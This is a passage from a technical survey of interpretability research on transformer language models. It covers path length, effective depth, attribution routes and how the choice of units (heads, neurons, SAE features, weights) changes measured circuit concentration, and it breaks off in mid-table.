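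Dong and colleagues infer that a network with skip connections relies on short paths, because a long path resembles a deep network without skip connections. This inference has less support than their theorem. With skip connections, the attention patterns depend on the whole residual stream, which has not collapsed, so the cubing doesn't carry over to single paths. A path that adds the same large vector at every position can still change the prediction at the last one. The theorem also applies to attention without a causal mask, where tokens can attend to later tokens, unlike in GPT-2.

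They also ran a direct test on six-layer networks with two or three heads per layer, trained normally to memorise random labels, sort letters or find which points lie on the edge of a cluster. They then sampled paths of a single length, added up the paths' outputs and measured the accuracy of that sum alone.

Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths. The test shows that short paths work better alone, but long paths could still correct short ones when the two are combined. Sampling also favours short paths. A six-layer network with two heads per layer has 12 paths through one head but 240 through four, so a sample of the same size covers a much smaller share of the four-head paths. The networks are also tiny,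 and the results may not extend to language models with MLPs.

### What later layers contribute

Csordás and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 70B measured layers rather than paths, but one of its experiments shows which layers build on each other. They skipped one layer, ran the rest of the model and measured how much the output of each later layer changed:

change in layer l = ‖new output − old output‖ / ‖old output‖.

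Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a transformer had a large effect on many later layers. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, even though they took the largest change over all positions and prompts. The late layers still mattered for the prediction, so they seem to contribute mostly in parallel. If so, few strong paths would pass through several late layers. The early layers do depend on each other, but the experiment can't show how long the paths through them are.

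Another test skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few at the top. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these second-half layers refine the current prediction instead of computing results that later tokens can use. Predictions read from each intermediate layer supported this, since they began to approach the final prediction at about the same depth.

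A third version removed a layer's output from the input of only one later layer, which is close to ablating a single edge between them. For effects on later tokens, a few pairs of layers stood out, and they were not always close together. This looks more like concentration than the other results, but each pair still combines all the heads and MLP units in two layers.

They also found no sign that models used more layers for questions with more reasoning steps. When they trained linear maps from a shallow model's layers to those of an independently trained deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers. This doesn't settle how long the paths are, because the extra layers could form a longer chain of small steps or work in parallel.

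### Effective depth

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, reduce depth use to one number. They compare the residual stream after each pair of layers, using a similarity score s that runs from 0 to 1. Their formula simplifies to

effective depth = L² / Σₗ Σₘ s(l, m),

where L is the number of layers and the sums include each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. If all the states are identical, the result is 1. If they are completely unrelated, it is L.

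In models with at least 7 billion parameters, the effective depth was between 1.15 and 2.30, although the models have 32 to 64 layers. Gahtan and colleagues warn against concluding from this that most layers are wasted. The residual stream keeps everything earlier layers wrote, so its states are similar from layer to layer even if every layer adds something new.

If each layer adds an update of the same size that is uncorrelated with the others, the similarity between the states after l and m layers is l/m, for l smaller than m. With three layers, the pairwise similarities are 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, and the effective depth is 9 / (3 + 2 × 1.5) = 1.5. For L layers, the effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which stays below 2 at any depth.

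Fifteen of the sixteen models in the study fell below this reference value, typically by 20–44%. Gahtan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to correlation between the updates of different layers. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, also fell below the reference value once they corrected for unusually large activations at the first token.

The measure doesn't describe paths. Each layer could compute a nonlinear function of the previous layer's update that is uncorrelated with that update. Every late update would then depend on a long chain of layers, but the effective depth would still be 2L/(L + 1).

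### Do harder problems use more layers?

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this with short stories about families. For instance, if Michael's son has a sister, Elizabeth, the model should work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Answering takes 2 to 10 such steps, and the stories contain no distracting facts. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to find it in one forward pass. By contrast, Csordás and colleagues averaged their measure over whole answers, which could blur differences between easy and hard steps.

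Curth and colleagues used the model's final output step to convert the residual stream after each layer into a prediction. In several of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, plausible answers to easy questions appeared several layers earlier than answers to hard ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The researchers also changed one family relation in a story, then restored the original activations at one layer and token at a time. Models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain of relations was longer.

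They call the evidence for pretrained models limited. The evidence was clearer after they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, especially when the training did not try to preserve general language ability. At least some models can therefore use more depth when a task needs it, and a result from easy prompts may not carry over to hard ones. But this evidence is again about layers, and a model could use more layers by reading several relations in parallel, without making any path longer.

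### One best route or all routes

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, return to paths and ask whether the best one predicts a token's influence better than the sum of all of them. Their graph has a node for each token after each layer. The edge from token j to token i in one layer has the weight

c = ½ (attention from i to j, averaged over heads, + 1 if i = j).

They treat 1/c as a resistance, add up the resistances along each route, and score each input token by the inverse of the smallest total among its routes to the answer position. For example, suppose a token's attention to itself is always 0.5, so staying at a position adds a resistance of 1.33 per layer. In a three-layer model, a route that makes one jump with an attention weight of 0.25 has a total resistance of 1.33 + 8 + 1.33 = 10.7. A route with two jumps of weight 0.5 has a total of 4 + 4 + 1.33 = 9.3, so it would determine the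 token's score, which shows that a single low attention weight can rule out a route.

Jin and colleagues compared this score with two that combine many routes. Attention rollout multiplies the edge weights along each route and adds up the products, like the total path strengths used earlier. Attention flow treats the edge weights as capacities and finds the largest flow the edges could carry. To measure real influence, they replaced tokens one at a time and recorded how much the model's answer changed. The table gives each score's average rank correlation with these effects in three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model.

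| Task | Prompts | Best route (RIFT) | Rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | 283 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Look up a value in two steps | 34 | 0.68 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| Recall the first of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Questions about Wikipedia paragraphs | 128 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Two different random replacements of the same token agreed with each other at only 0.59–0.71, so the scores for the best route are high.

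The summed scores did badly because early tokens have more routes to the answer. A 28-layer model has 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Attention flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 Qwen3 prompts. The number of routes seems to be the main problem. Rollout adds up the products of weights along all routes, and using only the route with the largest product gave an average correlation just 0.01 to 0.10 lower than RIFT's.

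This doesn't establish that one route carries most of a prediction. The graph ignores what each head moves, so the many weak routes may carry little or cancel out in the real model, even though their attention weights add up. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that content travels through a few strong routes. Their test ranks only 12 tokens per prompt, many of them chosen because they belong to the relevant facts. On the artificial tasks, a score that only marks those tokens reached 0.65–0.70.

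For the token that contained the answer, the best route made a single jump between positions in 94–100% of prompts, depending on the data set. A single-jump route can still be a long path in the sense used above, because it spends every other layer at the source or the answer position, where any number of MLPs and heads may change the vector. The measure also favours single jumps, since averaging attention over heads penalizes most jumps. Most of the prompts that need two lookups also had single-jump routes, which show where the model read the answer but leave out the earlier lookup that determined where to read.

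## How the choice of units changes the result

Jin and colleagues' graph averages all the heads in a layer, while an attribution graph divides each MLP into thousands of features. These choices change the measured concentration even when the model and prompt stay the same. Part of the change is arithmetic and doesn't reflect how the model works.

### Splitting positive scores

Suppose a model has 100 heads. Ten of them hold 90% of the total score, 9% each, and the other 90 share the remaining 10% equally. Now split each head into 50 units, one for each source position it reads from. In each head, two of these units hold 90% of the head's score, 45% each, and the other 48 share the remaining 10% equally.

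| Units | Number | Share of each | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong heads, main positions | 20 | 4.05% | 81% |
| Other heads, main positions | 180 | 0.05% | 9% |
| Strong heads, minor positions | 480 | 0.019% | 9% |
| Other heads, minor positions | 4,320 | 0.0002% | 1% |

Reaching 90% of the score took 10 of 100 heads before the change of units and takes 200 of 5,000 units after it. The number of units needed is 20 times as large, but their share of the graph falls from 10% to 4%.

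| Measure | 100 heads | 5,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set holding 90% | 10 (10%) | 200 (4%) |
| Gini coefficient | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Participation ratio | 12.3 | 30.4 |
| Effective number | 17.2 | 65.6 |

The split makes the score look more concentrated by the table's fractions and less concentrated by its counts. If scores are positive and every unit splits into the same number of parts, M, the split can never lower the count or raise the fraction. Suppose the smallest set holding 90% has k heads before the split and k′ units after it. The k′ units belong to at most k′ heads, which together hold at least 90%, so k′ is at least k. All the parts of the original k heads also hold at least 90%, so k′ is at most Mk. The total number of units also grows by a factor of M, so the fraction cannot rise. A lower percentage in a finer graph is therefore not by itself a finding about the model.

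### Splitting scores of mixed sign

When scores have signs, the total changes too. Suppose a unit's score s is the sum of the scores of its parts. By the triangle inequality,

|s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M| ≤ |s₁| + |s₂| + … + |s_M|.

Adding this up over all units shows that splitting never lowers the total absolute score, and raises it whenever a unit has parts of opposite sign. This applies to EAP scores because each is a dot product with a gradient, so a unit's score is the sum of its parts' scores. True ablation effects generally don't add up this way.

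*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* uses three edges to illustrate the problem. They score 100, 1 and −10 at one token position and −100, 3 and 12 at another. Summed over positions, the scores are 0, 4 and 2, with a total absolute score of 6. Keeping the positions separate raises the total to 226 and the first edge's share of it from 0% to 88%.

The limits on k′ also fail when signs are mixed. For example, if ten edges score 1 each and an eleventh scores +1,000 at one position and −1,000 at another, reaching 90% of the absolute score takes nine edges before the split by position but only two units after it.

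### Layers and heads

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small at several levels at once. The method learns masks as Edge Pruning does, but for attention steps, MLPs, heads and neurons instead of edges. Masking a whole MLP also removes all its neurons.

The tasks were IOI, greater-than and a pronoun task, in which the model should continue "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The table shows what each circuit kept.

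| Units | IOI | Pronouns | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention steps (of 12) | 4 (33%) | 5 (42%) | 5 (42%) |
| Heads (of 144) | 21 (15%) | 37 (26%) | 28 (19%) |
| MLPs (of 12) | 12 (100%) | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| MLP neurons (of 36,864) | 24,564 (67%) | 1,333 (3.6%) | 4,570 (12%) |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

(For IOI, the paper's summary lists 12,300 neurons as kept, but its layer-by-layer counts show that this is the number removed.)

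The fractions had to fall from MLPs to neurons, because a neuron can stay in the circuit only if its MLP does. The change in the order of the tasks is more informative. IOI has the smallest circuit by heads and the largest by MLP neurons, and the pronoun task has the reverse, so which behaviour is more concentrated depends on the unit.

The sizes at different levels also depend on penalty coefficients that Haider and colleagues set by hand: 5.0 for hidden MLP neurons, 3.0 for heads and 0.1 for whole MLPs. These differences could affect the comparison between 15% of heads and 100% of MLPs in IOI. They are less likely to explain the reversal between tasks, because all three tasks used the same penalties.

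Counting whole attention steps can hide how few heads are involved. One of the four attention steps in the IOI circuit is kept because of a single head. The circuit also has no heads in layers 2 to 9, so it leaves out all four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in the hand-found circuit. It still matches the full model's logit difference, possibly because the removed heads keep running on a corrupted prompt with the same sentence pattern, which could still give later heads the position of the repeated name.

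Haider and colleagues also converted their circuits to edges to compare them with EAP circuits of the same edge fraction. On IOI, with 3.3% of the edges, the EAP circuit involved 116 heads and theirs involved 21. The Edge Pruning circuit kept slightly more edges, involved 41 heads and matched the full model better than either (KL divergence 0.36). The fraction of edges in a circuit is therefore a poor guide to how many components a person would have to understand.

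### Heads at separate token positions

Most circuit methods merge an edge's scores over all token positions. To see how much this matters, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI by absolute scores at each position, and again by signed scores summed over positions. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, while lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed in only 3.9%. Using the largest absolute score at any position, instead of the sum of absolute scores, changed 17.5% of the list.

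The effect on circuit size is larger. On the greater-than task, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of the reduction comes from how edges are counted. A greater-than prompt has 12 tokens, and an ordinary circuit has to include an edge at all of them, so an edge that matters at only one position is counted twelve times. This explains at most a twelvefold reduction, so better selection of edges probably contributed as well.

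Comparing positions is also a problem when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token of one prompt may not correspond to the fifth token of another. The researchers handle this with a schema, a list of spans such as "subject" or "start year" that every prompt contains. The schema is another choice of units that affects the result. For the greater-than task, a language model asked to write a schema put all four digits of the start year in one span. The human-made schema separated the last two digits, which decide the answer, and gave circuits that were more faithful at small sizes but less faithful at larger ones. When the researchers also told the language model which tokens mattered most to GPT-2 small, it separated the digits too.

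### Neurons

The word "neuron" can refer to two different units in an MLP. Hidden neurons are the units inside the MLP, and the activation function applies to each one separately. The MLP then multiplies their activations by a matrix to get its output vector, and some studies treat each entry of that vector as a neuron.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made of hidden neurons with circuits made of output entries in Llama 3.1 8B. On a subject-verb agreement task, where the model should follow "The parents" with "are" and not "is", the hidden-neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller.

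Both sets of numbers describe the same computation. A single hidden neuron writes a vector to the output, usually with mostly nonzero entries, so one active neuron can look like thousands of active output entries. Arora and colleagues suggest that contributions are more concentrated among hidden neurons because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to align its computation with individual neurons. Changing coordinates is not a split, so the earlier limits on k′ do not apply, and nothing restricts how much the concentration can change.

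With a better attribution method, relevance patching, about 200 hidden neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour, and ablating them nearly eliminated it. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units here.

The connections between neurons were far less sparse. Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 edges between them, and needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. That is about three times as many edges as GPT-2 small has between all its heads and MLPs, so a small set of neurons can still have too many connections for a person to follow.

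Arora and colleagues also traced one prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons whose scores were each at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the top five tokens. Together, these scores come to at least 128% of that sum. The total can exceed 100% because neurons on the same chain each get credit for the same signal, and because negative scores elsewhere offset positive ones. A neuron's percentage is therefore not its share of a fixed total.

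### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, unlike a transcoder, which reads one vector and reconstructs another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M from SAE features and from neurons. The feature circuits explained most of the model's performance with fewer than 100 nodes, averaged over four types of sentence, while the neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

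The SAEs missed 1–15% of the variance in the activations. As in attribution graphs, error nodes supply the missing part. Marks and colleagues point out that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, because a single error node holds an entire vector. When they removed the error nodes for the residual stream, the best performance the circuits could reach fell sharply, while removing those for attention and MLPs reduced it less. Small circuits also worked better for some sentences than others. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", a circuit of 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

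Arora and colleagues used the same benchmark and concluded that the gap between neurons and features came largely from the choice of neurons and of attribution method. Marks and colleagues had counted as neurons some vector entries that no activation function had acted on. With hidden neurons and relevance patching, neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B were about as small and as faithful as SAE circuits. This shows that features are not always the more concentrated unit, but the older result might still hold in Pythia-70M, which is more than 100 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

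Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features beat neurons on all their metrics, but their neuron baseline set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero, which discards many small contributions. Arora and colleagues object that the study lacks the obvious comparison, which is to run the same tracing method with all the neurons in place of the transcoder.

### Ten per cent of what?

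*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares three kinds of unit in Gemma-2-2B on the same six tasks, using the same rule to choose each circuit. The rule selects the top 10% of units by attribution score for each prompt, and a task's circuit consists of the units selected on at least half of its prompts.

| Units | Number in the model | Top 10% on one prompt | Average task circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
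| Heads and MLPs | 234 | 24 | about 23 (10%) |
| Hidden MLP neurons | 239,616 | about 24,000 | 2,242 (0.9%) |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 1,070–3,110 | 226 (0.05%) |

The percentages in the last column range from 10% to 0.05%, but they are shares of very different units. On the addition task, the top 24 components included an average of 23.7 of the model's 26 MLPs. Those MLPs contain about 91% of the model's hidden neurons, so a circuit with 10% of the components can contain nearly all the neurons.

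Most features are inactive on any given prompt, so the top 10% came only from the 10,700 to 31,100 features that could receive a nonzero score. This rule alone made the list for each prompt 8 to 22 times shorter for features than for neurons, so it could account for the resulting task circuits being ten times smaller.

Removing either kind of circuit reduced accuracy by similar amounts. On the four tasks where removal mattered most, ablating the feature circuit removed 57–75% of the model's accuracy beyond the loss from ablating a random set of the same size, compared with 61–103% for the neuron circuit. This is better evidence for concentration in features than the circuit sizes are, because it shows that about a tenth as many features as neurons can have a comparable effect.

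Finer units also vary more between prompts. On average, the task circuit covered only 9% of the neurons and 17% of the features in a single prompt's top 10%, compared with 91–100% of the heads and MLPs on every task. In IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features sharply reduced the probability of the correct name. The recurring features seem to encode the sentence template, while the ones that select the name change with the prompt. A behaviour can therefore be concentrated in a few features on each prompt but involve many features across prompts.

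### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several more specific ones. The effect on concentration depends on whether the new features are active together. In Ameisen and colleagues' acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital", each for different cases and contexts, and all three are active on the same prompt. One node becomes three, so it takes more nodes to reach a given share. If only one of the new features is active in each context, the count on a single prompt stays the same, but the count over many prompts rises and prompts share fewer features.

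The number of active features can stay constant while the dictionary grows. Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders for the 18-layer model ranged from 300,000 to 10 million features. The larger ones reconstructed the MLPs better, with roughly the same number of features active per token. The active fraction is therefore about 33 times smaller in the largest transcoder than in the smallest, although a person would have about as many features to read.

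A test in Gemma-2-2B suggests that splitting doesn't always have a large effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its analysis on three tasks with dictionaries four times as large. The overlap between prompts stayed the same for two tasks and fell slightly for the third.

Which features are learned is less stable than how many. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that SAE features, like those of the transcoders discussed earlier, vary with the random seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without its features being reproducible, and that reproducibility improves with more training data.

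### Supernodes

Ameisen and colleagues reverse splitting with the hand-made groups mentioned earlier, which they call supernodes. They put the three "Digital" features in one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym and all three features feed the same later nodes. The same grouping would be wrong on a prompt where the difference between "digital" and "DIGITAL" mattered.

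Grouping reduces the count and, if the groups are of similar size, tends to raise the fraction. It would also restore the path strength lost when a feature was split in the earlier five-path graph. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. When they do, the triangle inequality becomes an equality, so the group's absolute score equals the sum of its members' absolute scores.

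Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping methods, such as clustering features by their output vectors, but none could produce all the groups they needed. The number of supernodes, or groups of features, therefore depends on who draws the diagram. The diagrams also leave out parts of the graph that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem" in addition prompts, and they deliberately did not measure whether the groups shown are sufficient. In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues likewise picked 23 of the 257 neurons and sorted them into six clusters. A diagram with six boxes can be a readable summary without showing how much of the prediction those boxes account for.

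### Single weights

The smallest unit is a single weight, one of the numbers the model learns in training. GPT-2 small has 124.5 million of them. An MLP has about 4.7 million weights and a head about 197,000, so counting each as one node hides a 24-fold difference in size. Before Haider and colleagues remove any neurons, their IOI circuit has 33 of the 156 heads and MLPs, or 21%, but about 49% of the model's weights.

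A weight is the same at every token position and on every prompt, so its score combines positions that a position-aware graph separates. Weights are therefore coarser units than heads scored separately at each position, even though each head contains many weights.

Searching among so many units also makes it easier to find a circuit that the model doesn't use. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that pruning models trained to have few nonzero weights can find small, readable circuits that do not reflect the original model's computation. It cites earlier work in which similar pruning masks produced good performance on image tasks even when applied to networks with random weights.

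### Which statistics survive

Splitting a unit into parts does not change the signed total of an additive score, but it can change the absolute total. If two graphs divide the heads differently, the signed scores within each head should add up to the same number in both, provided that the prompts and the scoring method match. Studies can therefore be compared by their signed totals at the finest level they share, such as the head or the layer.

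The effective number is the easiest measure of concentration to carry over from one choice of units to another. Units with a score of zero don't affect it, so a larger dictionary with the same active features leaves it unchanged. Splitting units changes it by an amount given by the chain rule for entropy from the earlier discussion of paths. In the example with 100 heads, the entropy is 2.85 between heads and 1.34 within them, which gives effective numbers of 17.2 heads and 3.8 positions per head. Their product is the 65.6 in the table. Reporting the two factors separately would let readers compare a study with work at either level. For scores of mixed sign, the calculation works only if a head's score is the sum of its parts' absolute scores, which a head-level study would not normally report.

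Counts and fractions both work less well, because the count rose 20-fold in the example and the inactive units in a larger dictionary lower the fraction.

The effect of ablating a fixed part of the model also doesn't depend on the choice of units. Keeping ten whole heads is the same intervention as keeping all 500 of their head-position units, so the faithfulness is identical. A finer graph just adds the option of keeping some of those units without the others. With SAE features, keeping all the features of a layer reproduces the original activations only if one keeps the error node too.

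## How concentration varies with task and model size

Edge fractions from two studies are hard to compare if the models differ in size, even when the studies define nodes and edges the same way. A model with n attention heads has about n²/2 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and each pair has three edges, so the graph has roughly 3n²/2 edges. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, this gives 31,104, close to the true 32,491. The table shows what fraction of the edges a 1,000-edge circuit would contain in four models.

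| Model | Parameters | Heads | Edges | 1,000 edges as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.12 billion | 144 | 32,491 | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 512 | 386,713 | 0.26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 1,024 | 1,592,881 | 0.063% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 1,200 | 2,235,025 | 0.045% |

If a circuit grows in proportion to the number of heads, a model with ten times as many heads has ten times as many circuit edges to interpret, but they make up a ten times smaller fraction of all edges. Parameter count is a poor guide to graph size. GPT-2 XL has less than a fifth of Llama-3-8B's parameters but more edges, because it has more heads.

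### One task in four models

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* comes closest to a controlled comparison across models, because it uses the same method, target and sentence template for all four. After "The victim was examined by the", a model should give higher logits to nouns for people, and after "The victim was blinded by the", to nouns for things or events. The metric is the average logit of about 450 nouns for people minus that of a similar number of other nouns.

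The study merges the query, key and value edges between two components into one connection, so its graphs are about a third of the usual size. The graph sizes below follow from the number of layers and heads in each model, and they reproduce the 1.74% the study reports for Qwen 3.

| Model | Connections | Circuit at 85% faithfulness | Fraction | Nodes in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11,611 | 1,342 | 11.6% | 109 of 158 |
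| Gemma 3 4B | 46,326 | 4,992 | 10.8% | 156 of 308 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 238,323 | 16,806 | 7.1% | 508 of 702 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 689,599 | 12,017 | 1.7% | 668 of 1,190 |

The fraction of connections needed falls as the graph grows, but the three larger models still need 4 to 13 times as many connections as GPT-2 small. Qwen's circuit looks by far the most concentrated by fraction, yet it involves more than half of the model's components. Random circuits of the same sizes had a faithfulness of about 0, so faithfulness depends on which connections are selected, not just how many.

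These sizes can change with the prompts. When the researchers replaced the common nouns with names of people and names of places, organisations and products, Llama's circuit, which had been the largest of the four, shrank from 16,806 connections to 1,358 (0.6%), the smallest fraction. GPT-2 small's circuit shrank only to 995 (8.6%) and Qwen's to 8,836 (1.3%), while Gemma's stayed the same. The prompts also differed between models, because the researchers kept only those that each model got right. When all four used the same 3,076 prompt pairs, three of the circuits kept their sizes and Qwen's again fell to 8,836.

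The behaviour can take thousands of connections to reproduce, but the number it cannot do without varies much less. Corrupting only the 20 highest-scoring connections reduced faithfulness to 0.06 or less in every model, while no other set of 20 that the researchers tried reduced it below 0.58. Some of these top connections carry the embedding into the first MLP, so corrupting them disturbs information that much of the model uses.

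Older work covers a wider range of model sizes but is harder to compare. In 2023, DeepMind researchers identified a small set of heads and MLPs that write the answer's letter to the output when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They looked for important components, not edges, so their result gives no fraction of the roughly 40 million edges Chinchilla would have by the usual count. A 2024 study of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters found that circuits tended to be larger in larger models, even when the models seemed to use the same algorithm. But the fraction of edges in a circuit can fall as models grow. For circuits that copy text, it falls from 30.9% to 2.8% across Pythia models.

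### Several tasks in one model

Three tasks in GPT-2 small can be roughly compared because their EAP-IG circuits all have an 85% target. In Elimadi's tests, greater-than took 128 edges (0.4%) and IOI took 1,000 (3.1%). The animacy circuit has about 3,100 edges (nearly 10%) when each merged connection counts as up to three. The animacy researchers suggest that their task needs more edges because it combines word meanings with knowledge of which events are plausible.

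Differences in method could explain much of the threefold gap between IOI and animacy, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole 24-fold gap between greater-than and animacy. Elimadi's corruption for IOI makes a given score easier to reach, which shrinks the IOI circuit. The animacy study selects merged connections, which enlarges its circuit by including edges that might not have qualified individually. It also inserts clean values into a corrupted run, which probably shrinks the circuit.

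Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses the average gap between faithfulness and 1, which avoids choosing a faithfulness target. Nikankin and colleagues report the scores below for EAP-IG with greedy selection. If faithfulness stayed at 0 up to some fraction of edges and then jumped to 1, the score would equal that fraction, so multiplying a score by the number of edges gives a rough equivalent size, shown in brackets.

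| Model | Edges | IOI | Multiple choice | School science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 0.031 (1,000) | – | – |
| Gemma-2 2B | 74,218 | 0.066 (4,900) | 0.088 (6,500) | 0.046 (3,400) |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 179,749 | 0.037 (6,700) | 0.185 (33,200) | – |

The equivalent sizes show that the order of the tasks depends on the model. In Qwen, multiple choice has a score five times as high as IOI, but in Gemma the two scores are fairly close. Gemma's lowest score is on the science questions, which look to a person like the hardest of the three tasks. The equivalent sizes aren't the sizes of measured circuits, because circuits that overshoot the model also raise the score.

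Small differences in this table mean little. GPT-2 small had a higher IOI score than Qwen on the validation prompts (0.041 against 0.025), but a lower one on the test prompts shown in the table. Qwen's multiple-choice score was the highest in both sets.

For IOI, the fraction also doesn't always fall with model size. Gemma has a larger graph than GPT-2 small, but its score is twice as high. Llama-3.1 8B has the lowest fraction, with a score of about 0.01. That is equivalent to between 8,000 and 24,000 edges, which is probably the highest count.

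Mueller and colleagues focus their benchmark on combinations of task and model with at least 75% accuracy, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) follows the same rule. The rule makes sense because a circuit for a behaviour the model lacks would explain nothing. But it prevents the benchmark from comparing a task that a large model does well with the same task in a model that barely manages it.

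### Gender knowledge in larger models

A circuit can be a small fraction of a model's edges and still be large. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, searched for circuits that predict gendered words in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. One type of prompt is completed by a pronoun ("The nurse is nice, isn't") and another by a gender ("The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:"). They used EAP-IG with a target of 80%, and tested circuits of 10,000 edges, 20,000 edges and so on.

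The paper calls these circuits quite small because, in Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 edges are 0.63% of the graph and 100,000 are 6.3%. However, 10,000 edges would be almost a third of the graph in GPT-2 small. The search could not have found a circuit of 1,000 edges, because the smallest size it tested was 10,000.

Circuits for different gender tasks had much in common. Llama's circuits for predicting gender had an average faithfulness of 0.77 across the gender prompts and 0.73 on the pronoun prompts. A circuit found using stereotypes (for example, that nurturing people are women) fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts that contained a pronoun instead. Adding such tasks to a dataset might therefore add few edges to the circuit.

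### Single questions

Animacy, IOI and gender prompts follow templates, but most prompts people write don't. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) looked for a separate circuit for each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The corrupted prompt keeps the options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuit has to supply the link between the question and the options.

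The usual faithfulness ratio is unstable for single questions, because the corrupted prompt may give nearly the same result as the original. Wu and Barez use

score = 1 − min(|b − m| / |b − b′|, 1),

where m, b and b′ are again the results of the circuit, the full model and the full model on the corrupted prompt. For one marketing question, b was −0.04, b′ was −0.16 and m was 0.10. The usual ratio gives about 2.2, which would pass any minimum target, while the new score is 0 because the circuit overshot by more than the gap between the two prompts.

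Plain EAP-IG did badly on these questions. On the astronomy questions, it needed about 100,000 edges, or 26% of those in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to beat randomly chosen edges. Wu and Barez improved on this by having GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They built a circuit from the edge scores of each of the ten versions and kept the one that worked best on the original question.

| Model | Edge scores from | Edges | Edge fraction | Average score |
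|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | The question alone | 200,000 | 51.7% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Best of ten versions | 5,000 | 1.3% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | The question alone | 300,000 | 19% | Below 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Best of ten versions | 5,000 | 0.3% | 0.4 |

The 40-fold difference in the 1B model comes entirely from the search, another case of a poor ranking making a model look dense.

Choosing the best of ten circuits by the reported score raises that score, but this explains only part of the improvement, because the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Random circuits score 0.1–0.2 on these questions, so 0.6 is less impressive than it would be if they scored 0.

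The 5,000 edges are a smaller fraction of the 8B model's edges than of the 1B model's, but the 8B model also scores lower. Matching the 1B model's score of 0.6 would presumably take more edges. The models were also tested on different questions, the 1B model on nine MMLU subjects and the 8B model on astronomy and multiplication.

Wu and Barez also tested each circuit's complement, meaning everything outside the circuit. It scored about as low as a random circuit, and they conclude that the model needs the circuit's edges. The low score is weak evidence that they found the right edges, because complements scored low for every search method, including those whose circuits failed. Removing a few thousand high-scoring edges seems to break the model whether or not those edges alone are enough to answer the question.

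### Do harder versions need more edges?

Comparing easy and hard versions of one task avoids many of the differences between studies. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* makes this comparison with circuits fixed at 5% of edges, which is 1,625 edges in GPT-2 small, about 46,800 in Qwen2.5-7B and 79,644 in Llama-3.1-8B. If harder versions need larger circuits, they should have lower faithfulness at this fixed percentage. The table gives the faithfulness of each EAP-IG circuit on new prompts of the type used to find it.

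| Version of the task | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with two people | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
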